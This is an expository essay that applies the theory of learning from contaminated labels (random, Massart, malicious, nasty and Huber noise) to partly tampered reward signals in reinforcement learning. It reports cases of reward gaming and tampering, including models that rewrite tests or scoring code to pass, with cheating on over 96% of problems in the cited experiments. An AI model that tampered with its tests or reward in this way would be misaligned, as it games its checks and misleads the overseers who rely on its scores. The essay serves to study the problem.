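# What the theory of learning from contaminated labels says about partly tampered reward signals

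## Rewards as labels, and what it means to tamper with them

For some sixty years, researchers in statistics and theoretical computer science have studied how well a program can learn from contaminated data, meaning data that is partly wrong. They have proved both guarantees (a learner can still reach a given accuracy with a given amount of error in the data) and impossibility results. Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models by scoring what they do. These scores, called rewards, can be wrong too, and some programs learn to raise their score by interfering with the scoring, which researchers call reward tampering. The learner's own actions then help determine which data are wrong, so the old theorems may not apply to a partly tampered reward signal, even though it closely resembles a partly wrong data set.

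### Labelled examples and wrong labels

In supervised learning, a program receives labelled examples, each of which pairs an instance with a label, such as a picture with the word "cat". A true rule, called the concept, assigns labels to instances. The program is not given the concept and has to produce an estimate of it, called a hypothesis. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a newly drawn instance.

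Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, use the example of a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During her training she searches every traveller, notes features such as hairstyle and nervousness, and records whether she found contraband. She then settles on a rule for picking out smugglers. Her employers might accept a rule that is right 80% of the time, and want to be 98% sure that a single training period will produce one at least that good. This standard is called "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the 98% and "approximately" to the 80%.

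Now suppose some of her records are wrong. A search misses a well-hidden stash, or an ordinary traveller is caught with contraband that someone else slipped into his bag. The official can then measure only how often her rule disagrees with her records, not how often it is wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the field, defines "risk" as a hypothesis's disagreement with the truth and "disagreement rate" as its disagreement with the source of the examples, faulty or not. A learner with only faulty examples has to rely on the disagreement rate, and how badly this misleads it depends on how the errors arose.

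Statisticians studied the problem before computer scientists did. In 1964 Peter Huber considered measurements that mostly follow a bell curve, while a known fraction come from some other, unknown distribution. The ordinary average can then be very inaccurate, and Huber worked out which estimators, lying somewhere between the average and the median, are most robust. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, considered a harsher kind of contamination for programs that learn logical rules. For each example, there is a fixed probability that an adversary may choose both the instance and its label to do the most damage. Valiant's method tolerates this only at low error rates. Angluin and Laird replaced the adversary with random errors, and showed that a learner can then tolerate any error rate below one half, given enough examples.

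In all of this work, the rate of contamination does not depend on what the learner does. The searches miss the same share of hidden stashes whether the customs official is leaning towards a good rule or a bad one.

### From labels to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, takes an action and receives a numerical reward instead of being given the right answer. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution over them. Training makes the actions that brought high rewards more probable and the others less probable.

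Here a policy corresponds to a hypothesis and a reward to a label. The label "cat" is the right answer whatever the program guessed, but a reward is only a grade for the action the agent took, and it doesn't show whether another action would have earned more. The customs official has the same limitation once her training is over. She opens only the bags of travellers who look suspicious to her, so she never learns whether the ones she waved through were smuggling.

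Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, analyse this setting, also called the "partial-label problem". In each round the learner sees a context, picks one of K actions, and finds out the reward of that action alone. In the full-label version, it would then find out the reward of every action. By this measure, learning from rewards is not much worse than learning from labels, since the learner needs about K times as much experience to reach the same accuracy with the same confidence.

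In each round of that set-up, the world fixes the rewards of all K actions before the learner chooses. The learner's choice determines which of the K rewards it sees, and the reward it sees is the real one. An agent that can tamper breaks this last condition.

It therefore helps to distinguish two rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) does. The true reward is the one the designer intends an outcome to get, and the observed reward is the one the agent receives. The designer cares about true reward, but training responds to observed reward, so the two are related in much the same way as risk and disagreement rate.

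The gap between them can grow simply because a policy collects its own data and so receives no label for a safer action it never tries. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of language models on text versions of small grid-world puzzles. The models received one score, while a hidden score tracked safety. They earned high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden score, and further reinforcement learning widened the gap. According to the paper, the models were competent from the start, so they locked into strategies that earned high reward locally before they had discovered the safer ones.

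### Three ways a reward can be wrong

The mildest fault is random error, such as a grader misreading one answer in a hundred, regardless of who wrote it or how. Some good answers lose their reward and some bad ones gain one, but because the errors affect all answers alike, good answers still earn more than bad ones over many repetitions. Everitt and colleagues (2017) point out that most reinforcement learning methods allow for such noise. They are more worried about observed rewards that are wrong in a consistent direction.

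A fixed flaw in the reward rule is one way for that to happen. The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make the final goal easier to learn, and notes that this reward changed which policy was optimal. The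 game counted every target correctly, but under a rule that did not match what the designers wanted, so more data from the same rule would only have confirmed that circling earns a high score.

The remaining possibility is that the learner changes the measurement. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or causes a buffer overflow (a software fault in which data spill past their allotted memory), giving it the maximum observed reward. Even if the rule for scoring its housework is flawless, the measurement fails because of where the robot chose to stand.

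*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls what the boat did reward gaming and what the robot did reward tampering. A better reward model would in principle cure gaming, but it does not by itself prevent tampering, which bypasses or alters the reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also excludes gaming from tampering, and divides tampering by its target. An agent may tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. For example, a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that makes its reward always the maximum. Or an agent may tamper with the information that goes into the reward function, as a cleaning robot would by covering the camera that looks for dirt.

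These borders are not sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking, the umbrella term for unintended ways of obtaining reward, into flawed reward signals and loopholes in the training environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward signal and the environment together specify the task. In the shower example, one could say that the robot changed the measurement, or that the sensor always had the flaw of misreading when wet. The 2017 paper describes both the boat and the shower with a function that converts the true reward in each situation into the observed one. Where the measurement works, the function leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it returns the maximum whatever the true reward was. The cases look the same to the agent, since in each of them something it can do yields more reward than it should.

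Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but dropped the assumption because all of their examples violate it. In each example, the observed reward is high where the true reward is small or zero.

### An agent that tampers once in a hundred attempts

In their paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues judged that agents at the time were mostly not capable of serious tampering, but that has changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models it tested on programming and AI research tasks tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by obtaining the answer used to check their work.

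Such cases are hard to study because somebody has to establish the true reward for each attempt. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment where this is easy. The model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. It can fill in the blank correctly, but it can also change the target to a number it knows how to reach or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The observed reward depends on whether the test passes, apart from a small component for formatting. The researchers compute the true reward separately, by checking the answer against the original problem, and don't use it in training.

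An invented example with round numbers shows the structure of the problem. On each task, an agent either makes an honest attempt, which succeeds nine times in ten; makes a lazy attempt, which never succeeds and never gets a reward; or tampers with the test, which solves nothing but always gets the full reward.

| Action | Probability at the start | Mean true reward | Mean observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
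| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lazy attempt | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

In 1,000 tasks, this agent makes about 300 honest attempts, of which 270 succeed, and 690 lazy ones. It tampers in the other ten. It therefore collects 280 rewards, ten of which are false. Counting the zeros, only 1% of all its rewards are corrupted, and the average observed reward (0.28) is 0.01 above the average true reward (0.27), so the signal would look reliable to anyone who checked these totals.

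The honest attempt is the best action by true reward, with an average of 0.9. But an agent that maximized observed reward would always tamper, averaging a perfect 1 without solving anything.

Random errors at the same rate would not do this damage. Suppose that tampering had no effect, and that instead each reward flipped, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, with probability 0.01. The honest attempt would then have a mean reward of 0.892 instead of 0.9, and the other two actions a mean of 0.01 instead of 0, so the honest attempt would still rank first. Both signals are 1% corrupted at the start, but only the tampered one rewards the wrong action more than the right one.

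Khalifa and colleagues found that even a small amount of cheating in the demonstrations used for training can matter in practice. They first trained models on about 15,600 demonstrations that a stronger model had written and that had passed the test. About 1.2% had passed by cheating, and a filter based only on observed reward cannot remove such cases. After subsequent reinforcement learning, some of the models cheated on more than 96% of problems. However, one model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero throughout, and six of the eight models that skipped the demonstrations and went straight to reinforcement learning never started cheating. The 1.2% is a share of demonstrations, whereas the 1% in the invented example is a share of rewards, so the two figures are related but not equivalent.

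Knowing that only 1% of labels are corrupted gives the customs official a guarantee, because that rate is a property of her searches and stays fixed while she changes her mind about what smugglers look like. The agent's test gives a false result exactly when the agent tampers, so its corruption rate is the probability that its current policy tampers. Training is meant to change the policy, and this can change the rate too. Any guarantee from the agent's 1% therefore depends on whatever keeps that probability from rising.

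## The contamination models: who corrupts what, where and when

A contamination model specifies whether the wrong examples in a data set are picked by chance or by an adversary, whether the errors affect only the labels or also the instances, and whether their cause depends on the rest of the data. These details matter because a theorem that holds in one model can fail in another with the same error rate.

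All the models start from clean examples (x, c(x)), where the instance x is drawn from a probability distribution D and the true concept c labels each instance 0 or 1. The contamination rate is η. Several models also have an adversary, which represents the worst case and need not be a person. The errors Kearns and Li had in mind in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* included hardware faults, which may be rare but can mangle data in unpredictable ways.

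As a running example, suppose the customs official rates the nervousness of ten travellers from 1 to 10. Unknown to her, the smugglers are exactly those who score 6 or more. All ten scores are equally common among travellers, and the adversary wants smugglers to get through. The rate η is 0.4, which is far too high to be realistic but makes the corruption easy to see in ten records. In some of the models, a coin that lands heads with probability η is tossed for each example to decide whether it can be corrupted. Here the coin lands heads for travellers 4, 5, 6 and 10, as in a similar illustration by Diochnos.

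The table shows what the records might look like under each model defined below. S means smuggler, H means honest, and bold type marks the altered records.

| Traveller | Clean | Random | Massart | Malicious (labels only) | Agnostic or nasty (labels only) | Huber | Malicious | Nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 S | 9 S | 9 S | 9 S | **9 H** | 9 S | 9 S | **2 H** |
| 2 | 2 H | 2 H | 2 H | 2 H | 2 H | 2 H | 2 H | 2 H |
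| 3 | 7 S | 7 S | 7 S | 7 S | **7 H** | 7 S | 7 S | **5 H** |
| 4 (heads) | 1 H | **1 S** | 1 H | 1 H | 1 H | **8 H** | **7 H** | 1 H |
| 5 (heads) | 5 H | **5 S** | 5 H | 5 H | 5 H | **8 H** | **9 H** | 5 H |
| 6 (heads) | 6 S | **6 H** | **6 H** | **6 H** | **6 H** | **8 H** | **8 H** | **3 H** |
| 7 | 3 H | 3 H | 3 H | 3 H | 3 H | 3 H | 3 H | 3 H |
| 8 | 10 S | 10 S | 10 S | 10 S | 10 S | 10 S | 10 S | 10 S |
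| 9 | 4 H | 4 H | 4 H | 4 H | 4 H | 4 H | 4 H | 4 H |
| 10 (heads) | 8 S | **8 H** | 8 S | **8 H** | **8 H** | **8 H** | **10 H** | **1 H** |

### Errors in the labels

In Angluin and Laird's model, random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability η, whatever the instance, and η must be below one half. In the example, two honest travellers are recorded as smugglers and two smugglers as honest. Class-conditional noise is a variant with separate rates for false positives (a true 0 becomes a 1) and false negatives (a true 1 becomes a 0). The two rates must usually sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed one half.

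Massart noise lets the flip probability η(x) depend on the instance, as long as it never exceeds some bound below one half. This suits cases where some instances are harder to label than others, for example because they lie close to the dividing line between the classes. Suppose searches go wrong with probability 0.4 for travellers who score 5 or 6, and with probability 0.05 for everyone else. Ten records like these contain 1.2 errors on average. The table contains one error, for the smuggler who scored 6.

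Adversaries who can change only labels differ in how much freedom they have. Under malicious classification noise, coin tosses determine which labels the adversary may change, and it chooses which of those to flip. In the example, it leaves travellers 4 and 5 alone, since accusing honest people would not help the smugglers, and flips the other two. Diochnos shows that, when the true rule is among the candidates, this model is no harder than random noise for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. If the adversary flips every label it may, the result is random noise. Each flip it then takes back removes one disagreement from the true rule's count and at most one from any rival's, so the true rule does at least as well against its rivals as it would under random noise.

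Under agnostic noise, the adversary must choose where the errors fall before anyone draws the sample. It picks a false labelling rule that differs from c on instances with a total probability of at most η, and the learner receives labels from that rule. Here it could record everyone who scores from 6 to 9 as honest. The records of these and any further travellers would then fit the rule "only a 10 is a smuggler" perfectly. Under nasty classification noise, the adversary looks at the whole sample first and then flips a share η of its labels. With these ten travellers, it might well flip the labels of the same four.

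### Errors in whole examples

In Huber's 1964 model, applied to labelled examples, the learner receives a clean example with probability 1 − η and otherwise a draw from an outlier distribution. The adversary can choose any outlier distribution, including one whose labels follow no rule, but must choose it before sampling starts. In the table, the outlier distribution always produces an honest traveller with a score of 8.

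In Valiant's malicious noise model, examples arrive one at a time, and whenever the coin comes up heads, the adversary may replace the example with any instance and any label. Kearns and Li give it unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true concept, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but not of future examples. In the table, the adversary has already seen smugglers with scores of 9 and 7 before its first turn, so it uses two turns to invent honest travellers with those scores. It guesses a score of 8 for its third turn and uses its last to contradict the smuggler who scored 10. It cannot change the records of those three smugglers because their coins came up tails.

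*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) removes this last protection. Its adversary sees the complete clean sample and replaces whichever examples it chooses with whatever it likes. Some versions of the model let it replace exactly a share η of the examples. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the number of replacements varies as if a coin flip had decided each case, but the adversary still picks the targets. It could flip the same four labels as before. The table instead shows it swapping four of the five smugglers for honest travellers with low scores. Every label in the resulting data is correct, but the official has a record of only one smuggler, and any cut-off from 6 to 10 fits.

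| Model | Who picks the corrupted points? | What may change? | Does the corrupter see the sample? | Is the rate fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Label | No | Yes, η for every example |
| Massart noise | Chance | Label | No | No, it varies by instance up to a bound below ½ |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance, but the adversary may decline | Label | Only the examples so far | The rate of opportunities is η |
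| Agnostic noise | Adversary, in advance | Label | No | At most η overall |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary | Label | Yes | At most a share η of the sample |
| Huber contamination | Chance | Instance and label | No | Yes, η |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Instance and label | Only the examples so far | Yes, η |
| Nasty noise | Adversary | Instance and label | Yes | A share η, exactly or on average |

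Diochnos considers the first question so important that he reserves the word "noise" for models in which the adversary does not choose its targets. He classes the nasty models as poisoning attacks.

### What an adversary gains by seeing the sample

One model is at least as hard as another if its adversary can do everything the other's can. Blanc, Huang and colleagues use this to show that a learner that can handle any malicious adversary can also handle Huber contamination at the same rate. A malicious adversary can draw from any given outlier distribution each time the coin comes up heads, which gives the learner exactly the kind of data it would receive under Huber contamination. Nasty noise includes both malicious and agnostic noise as special cases, as *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) notes.

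It is harder to say whether the extra powers help the adversary. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) compares oblivious adversaries, who commit to a plan before the sample exists, with adaptive ones, who see the sample first. Seeing the sample can help enormously against a particular algorithm. In the paper's example, an algorithm receives fair coin tosses and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. With 10,000 tosses, say, it accepts about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary who can only bias the coin a little barely changes that. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and make the algorithm accept every time by changing at most 50 tosses, or 0.5% of the sample.

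The remedy is to request more data than the algorithm needs and throw most of it away. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this works in general. If an algorithm A uses n examples, its replacement requests a larger number m, lets the adversary corrupt them, and runs A on n of them chosen at random. In the coin example, an adversary who has arranged the total number of heads cannot also arrange the number in the random selection.

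To cover many models with one theorem, Blanc and Valiant describe each kind of corruption by a list of prices. For nasty noise, any change to an example costs 1/η. For agnostic noise, flipping a label costs 1/η and changing an instance costs infinitely much. The average cost per example must not exceed 1, so the adversary can change at most a share η of them. The theorem says that it is enough to request

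m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

examples. Here d is the number of forms in which the adversary may leave an example, counting the original one, so d is 2 if it can only flip a binary label. The adversary's best chance of bringing about any given outcome then differs by at most ε between the oblivious case with A and the adaptive case with its replacement.

This bound is polynomial but steep, since doubling n multiplies m by 16. Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a distribution is uniform over an unknown part of a list of N items, and the task is to estimate the size of that part. Blanc and Valiant show that about √N draws are enough if the adversary must decide what to remove before seeing the sample, but that about N are needed if the adversary can see the sample first. Repeated items are the main evidence of the size, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete them.

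The proof has to deal with the fact that a single oblivious adversary can't always imitate an adaptive one. Suppose again that the sample is a set of fair coin tosses and the adversary can change half of them. An adaptive adversary can look at the sample and make the tosses all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. A single oblivious adversary can't do this, because it has to produce independent tosses and these all agree with one another. But choosing at random between an oblivious adversary that always produces heads and one that always produces tails has the same effect. Blanc and Valiant show that after the random selection, every adaptive adversary is approximately equivalent to such a mixture of oblivious ones. At least one member of the mixture must do as well as the mixture's average, so the adaptive adversary gains almost nothing over the best oblivious one.

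Agnostic noise and nasty classification noise are therefore equivalent if the learner can obtain the larger sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues had already shown that Huber contamination and malicious noise are equivalent in the same sense.

### What an adversary gains by choosing its targets

Nasty and malicious noise differ in what the adversary can do to the data, as well as in when the adversary sees it. A nasty adversary can erase clean examples of its choice. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, points out that this may change the distribution of the clean examples that remain, whereas a malicious adversary can only inject false ones.

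With unlimited computing time the difference hardly matters, because a learner can search all the rules for the one that agrees best with the data, and its error is then of order η in either model. Blanc, Huang and colleagues asked whether the difference matters for efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They found that it depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution D or only for one it knows.

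The two models are essentially equivalent for a learner that has to work for every distribution. Suppose such a learner tolerates malicious noise. Thanks to subsampling, we need only consider an adversary who corrupts the distribution in advance, by removing a share η of the clean examples and adding the same share of false ones. The removal makes some instances rarer, as if fewer smugglers with scores from 6 to 9 had been travelling, but leaves the remaining labels correct. The learner therefore has to work for the remaining distribution too, and the added false examples are just Huber contamination, which it tolerates. If its error is at most ε on the remaining distribution, its error on the original one is at most ε(1 − η) + η, because at worst it is wrong about everything the adversary removed. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that no general conversion can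 improve on this bound.

A learner for a single known distribution has no such protection. For any factor r, however large, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a class of concepts that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. Their proof uses the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

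In their construction, some of the examples encode a secret key, and the labels of the others look random to anyone without the key. To hide a digit of the encoded key, a malicious adversary has to add an example that contradicts the clean one, like the smuggler and the honest traveller in the table who both score 9. The contradiction shows the learner that the digit is unreliable, and the code lets it recover the key even with many digits missing. A nasty adversary replaces the clean example, so the false digit looks like any other. Since the encoded keys contain few 1s, it can turn every 1 into a 0 by replacing only a few examples, after which all keys look the same.

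Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe this class as artificial and don't know whether natural ones behave the same way. They also show that the gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding both (x, 0) and (x, 1) to the data doesn't change their output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below one half. The factor of one half arises because a malicious adversary needs two false examples to imitate one replacement, one to cancel the clean example and one to take its place.

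### The distribution behind the data

Even the strongest of these adversaries works on data from a distribution that the learner cannot influence. The adversary of Kearns and Li may read the learner's internal state and tailor its false examples to it, but the clean examples still come from the same distribution, D, and the learner's error is measured on D. This remains true when the learner selects which data to use. Shen analyses a learner that works in phases and, after the first, keeps only the instances close to its current dividing line. Its selection depends on what it has learned, but each phase begins with fresh draws from D.

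In these results, "adaptive" means that the adversary has seen the sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues contrast this with online problems, where an adaptive adversary can change the input distribution in response to the algorithm's earlier behaviour. Subsampling does not defend against that, because it needs a complete sample from which to select at random. In reinforcement learning, the distribution can change even without an adversary, because the agent's actions affect which data it collects.

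## What can and cannot be learned from contaminated examples

Given enough clean examples from a fixed distribution, a learner can usually bring its error arbitrarily close to zero. Some kinds of contamination only increase the number of examples needed. Others keep the error above some minimum, however much data the learner collects. The outcome depends less on the rate of contamination than on whether the wrong labels can be concentrated in one part of the input space.

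### Random errors preserve the ranking

Suppose that each label flips with probability η and that a hypothesis has true error e. It disagrees with a record if the record is right and the hypothesis is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)e, or if the record is wrong and the hypothesis is right, which has probability η(1 − e). If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two labels. Adding the two probabilities gives

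disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e.

If η is 0.2, this comes to 0.2 + 0.6e. The customs official's records then disagree with the true rule 20% of the time, with a rule whose error is 10% about 26% of the time, and with a rule whose error is 30% about 38% of the time. These rates are all higher than the rules' true errors, but they still rank the rules correctly. Diochnos notes that the ranking holds even if the true rule is not among the candidates. The same formula explains why random errors were harmless in the invented example of the tampering agent, where they applied the same linear function to every action's mean reward.

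The noise does make the differences between hypotheses harder to see, because it shrinks them by a factor of 1 − 2η. To tell the true rule from one with error ε, the learner has to estimate each disagreement rate to within half the shrunken gap, or ε(1 − 2η)/2, and the number of examples this takes grows with the inverse square of the gap. For a finite set H of hypotheses that includes the true one, Angluin and Laird showed that

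m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements then has a true error below ε. If the official is choosing among 1,000 rules and wants an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5,900 records for η = 0.2, about 53,000 for η = 0.4, and 5.3 million for η = 0.49. At one half, every rule disagrees with half of the records and they are worthless.

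The learner doesn't need to know the error rate η in advance. The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules in a large sample is a good estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses an upper bound on η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, using a larger sample each time. It stops once some candidate disagrees with the data clearly less often than the current guess. This assumes that the errors are random and that the true rule is among the candidates.

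Massart noise, where the flip probability η(x) varies between instances, preserves less of the ranking. Each instance x that a hypothesis gets wrong adds 1 − 2η(x) to its disagreement with the labels, weighted by how common x is. If one rule is wrong about 10% of travellers, whose records never flip, and another is wrong about 20%, whose records flip with probability 0.4, the first has 10 percentage points more disagreement than the true rule and the second only 4, so the less accurate rule ranks higher. The true rule still ranks first, because every mistake adds some disagreement as long as η(x) stays below one half. With enough data, the learner can therefore bring its error towards zero.

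Label errors become far more damaging once an adversary chooses where they fall. When the adversary may flip only labels picked at random, the formula above still gives enough examples, provided each label is picked with a probability below one half. Diochnos contrasts this with an adversary that picks its own targets and can cause an error of ε by flipping only slightly more than a share ε/2 of the labels. Suppose the official's rules depend only on how many of a long list of warning signs a traveller shows. The adversary selects a few of these counts, which together cover just over 10% of travellers, and flips slightly more than half of the labels at each count. The rule that best fits the records is then wrong about all of these travellers, even though about 95% of the labels are correct.

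### Two true rules, one set of data

Kearns and Li proved that, under malicious noise, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain level. They did this by constructing two situations in which different rules are true but the learner receives the same data. Diochnos gives a version of the proof that fits the running example well.

Suppose the official has narrowed her search to two rules. The first classifies travellers as smugglers if their nervousness score is 6 or more, and the second if it is 7 or more. The rules differ only on travellers who score exactly 6, a share ε = 0.1 of all travellers. Under malicious noise at rate η, the adversary can use each of its turns to insert a mislabelled traveller who scores 6.

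| Record | Probability | Number in 1,100 records if η = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Any other score, right label | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 900 |
| Score of 6, right label | (1 − η)ε | 100 |
| Score of 6, wrong label | η | 100 |

The last two rows are equal when (1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε), which is 9.1% for ε = 0.1. Half of the travellers who score 6 are then recorded as smugglers and half as honest, whichever rule is true. The official has to classify these travellers one way or the other, and under one of the two rules she will be wrong about 10% of all travellers. A million more records would show the same even split. If the adversary controls more than 9.1% of the records, it can produce the same split by tampering with only 9.1%.

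The argument applies to any class containing two concepts that agree on one instance and disagree on another, which includes almost every class anyone would want to learn. Achieving an error below 1% requires keeping malicious noise below about 0.99%.

The adversary is powerful here because it can change the instance as well as the label. If it could change only the labels at the same random 9.1% of positions, it could mislabel travellers who really score 6 only when they happened to fall at those positions, and about 91% of their records would stay correct. By inventing travellers, it can concentrate all of its corruption on the one group about which the official has little evidence of her own.

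Solving the maximum tolerable noise rate for ε gives a minimum error. With malicious noise at rate η, no deterministic rule can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). For nasty noise, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz found a lower bound of 2η. The nasty adversary can choose which records to corrupt, so if 100 of 1,000 clean records have a score of 6, it can split their labels evenly by flipping only 50. It does as much damage with 5% of the records as the malicious adversary does with 9.1%. A learner with unlimited computing time can get arbitrarily close to both bounds by choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest records.

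### Tossing a coin, and other ways under the floor

The official could also toss a coin for every traveller who scores 6. She would be wrong about half of them in either situation, for an error of 5% instead of a possible 10%. Researchers knew by 1999 that no randomised rule could reduce the error below half the deterministic floor in the malicious model, but the best method with a reasonable sample size only reduced it to 6/7 of that floor. Blanc closed the gap in 2026 and also found the best possible error for the other models.

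| Corruption | Lowest error, deterministic rule | Lowest error, randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty noise, unknown distribution | 2η | 3η/2 |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 2η | η |
| Agnostic noise or nasty classification noise | 2η | η |

The figure of 3η/2 comes from substituting the optimal malicious error for ε in the earlier conversion from malicious to nasty noise, ε(1 − η) + η. A learner that knows the distribution can do better because it can tell when the adversary has removed some kinds of traveller. A large enough sample of travellers without labels can replace a full description of the distribution, provided nobody has tampered with the sample.

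Among deterministic rules, the one with the fewest disagreements is optimal in every row of the table. Blanc proved that no single algorithm achieves the randomised optimum for both malicious and agnostic noise, so getting the best guarantee requires knowing which kind of corruption is present.

The rule's coin tosses are essential only when the same instance comes up often. A customs office may prefer a rule without them, and if no two travellers are quite alike, the official can toss a coin once for each possible case in advance and fix the result. The resulting deterministic rule has almost the same error.

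The floors also assume the worst possible distribution. In the proof, nothing the official learns about other travellers helps her with those who score 6. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) shows that much lower error is possible when neighbouring examples are informative. The paper considers linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and assumes that the clean examples are well spread out and that none lie in a band around the true boundary. Minimising the hinge loss, a standard training method that penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, then gives negligible error on clean data even if an adversary flips some constant fraction of the labels.

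This works because each example pulls the boundary in its own direction during training. When examples are well spread in a space with d dimensions, the pulls of k false labels mostly cancel, leaving a total of about k/√d. An adversary that can also change the instances can line them up so that their pulls add up to k. Talwar's guarantee against such an adversary covers only a share of outliers proportional to the width of the empty band.

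### Corrupted numbers

Rewards are often numbers on a scale, and a false number can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the official wants to know the average weight of travellers' bags. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 5 kg, and under Huber contamination a share η = 0.1 of her records come from an arbitrary outlier distribution. If two possible averages are just under 1.4 kg apart, their bell curves overlap so much that an adversary can make the contaminated records follow the same distribution in both cases, by adding light bags if the true average is the higher one and heavy bags if it is the lower one. Any estimate will then be wrong by at least almost 0.7 kg in one of the two cases, however many bags she weighs. For small η, this minimum error is proportional to ησ.

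In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) extend the floor to linear regression. The learner estimates coefficients w from inputs x and responses y, where y equals w·x plus random noise of standard deviation σ. Each response has probability η of being open to replacement by an adversary, who cannot change the inputs. Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values w·x below the order of η²σ², which is the square of the earlier floor. No guarantee is possible at η = ½, because half of the responses could follow one set of coefficients and half another, and the learner could not tell which half was genuine.

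The paper's algorithm has an error close to the lower bound for any fixed η below one half. It alternates between fitting the coefficients and reweighting the data points. With enough data, its typical error is of order ησ√log(1/η), whatever the inputs are. The paper also extends the method to learners that choose actions.

This guarantee is valuable because it does not depend on R, the largest size the true values can have. Chen and colleagues point out that in many reinforcement learning tasks the outcome of any one action is fairly predictable, so σ is small, while outcomes differ enormously between ordinary and catastrophic situations, so R is large. The usual approach to regression, minimising a convex loss function, cannot match the guarantee because for some data it leaves a squared error of at least order η³Rσ.

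Two small extensions of the adversary's powers make R unavoidable for every algorithm. Suppose 99% of the inputs are 0 and 1% are 1, w is either 100 or −100, and there is no random noise. The response at input 0 is 0 for either value of w, so only the 1% of records with input 1 provide evidence about w.

Suppose first that the adversary can choose which 1% of the responses to corrupt. It picks the informative ones and sets them to 0, which makes the data the same for both values of w. The learner's best guess is then 0, which is off by 100 on 1% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.01 × 100² = 100. In general, this error is of order ηR². In the original model, selection by coin flip would have left about 99% of the informative records intact, and the value of w would have been obvious.

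Suppose a coin again chooses the records, but the adversary can change inputs as well as responses. Among 10,000 records, about 100 have input 1. The coin also selects about 100 records, nearly all with input 0, and the adversary changes their inputs to 1 and gives them responses of the wrong sign. The learner then gets roughly equal numbers of 100s and −100s at input 1, as the official did for the travellers who score 6, and its squared error is again of order ηR².

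All three adversaries corrupt 1% of the data. If σ is 1 in this example, the floor for responses corrupted at random is of order η²σ² = 0.0001, which is one millionth of 100.

The agent that tampers in ten of 1,000 tasks is like the case where the adversary picks which rewards to corrupt. All the rewards it has received for tampering are false, so no correct rewards for that action offset them. The correct rewards for honest attempts contain no information about the true value of tampering. A guarantee for rewards corrupted at random positions therefore doesn't apply to this agent, however low its overall rate of false rewards.

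### What a computer can find in reasonable time

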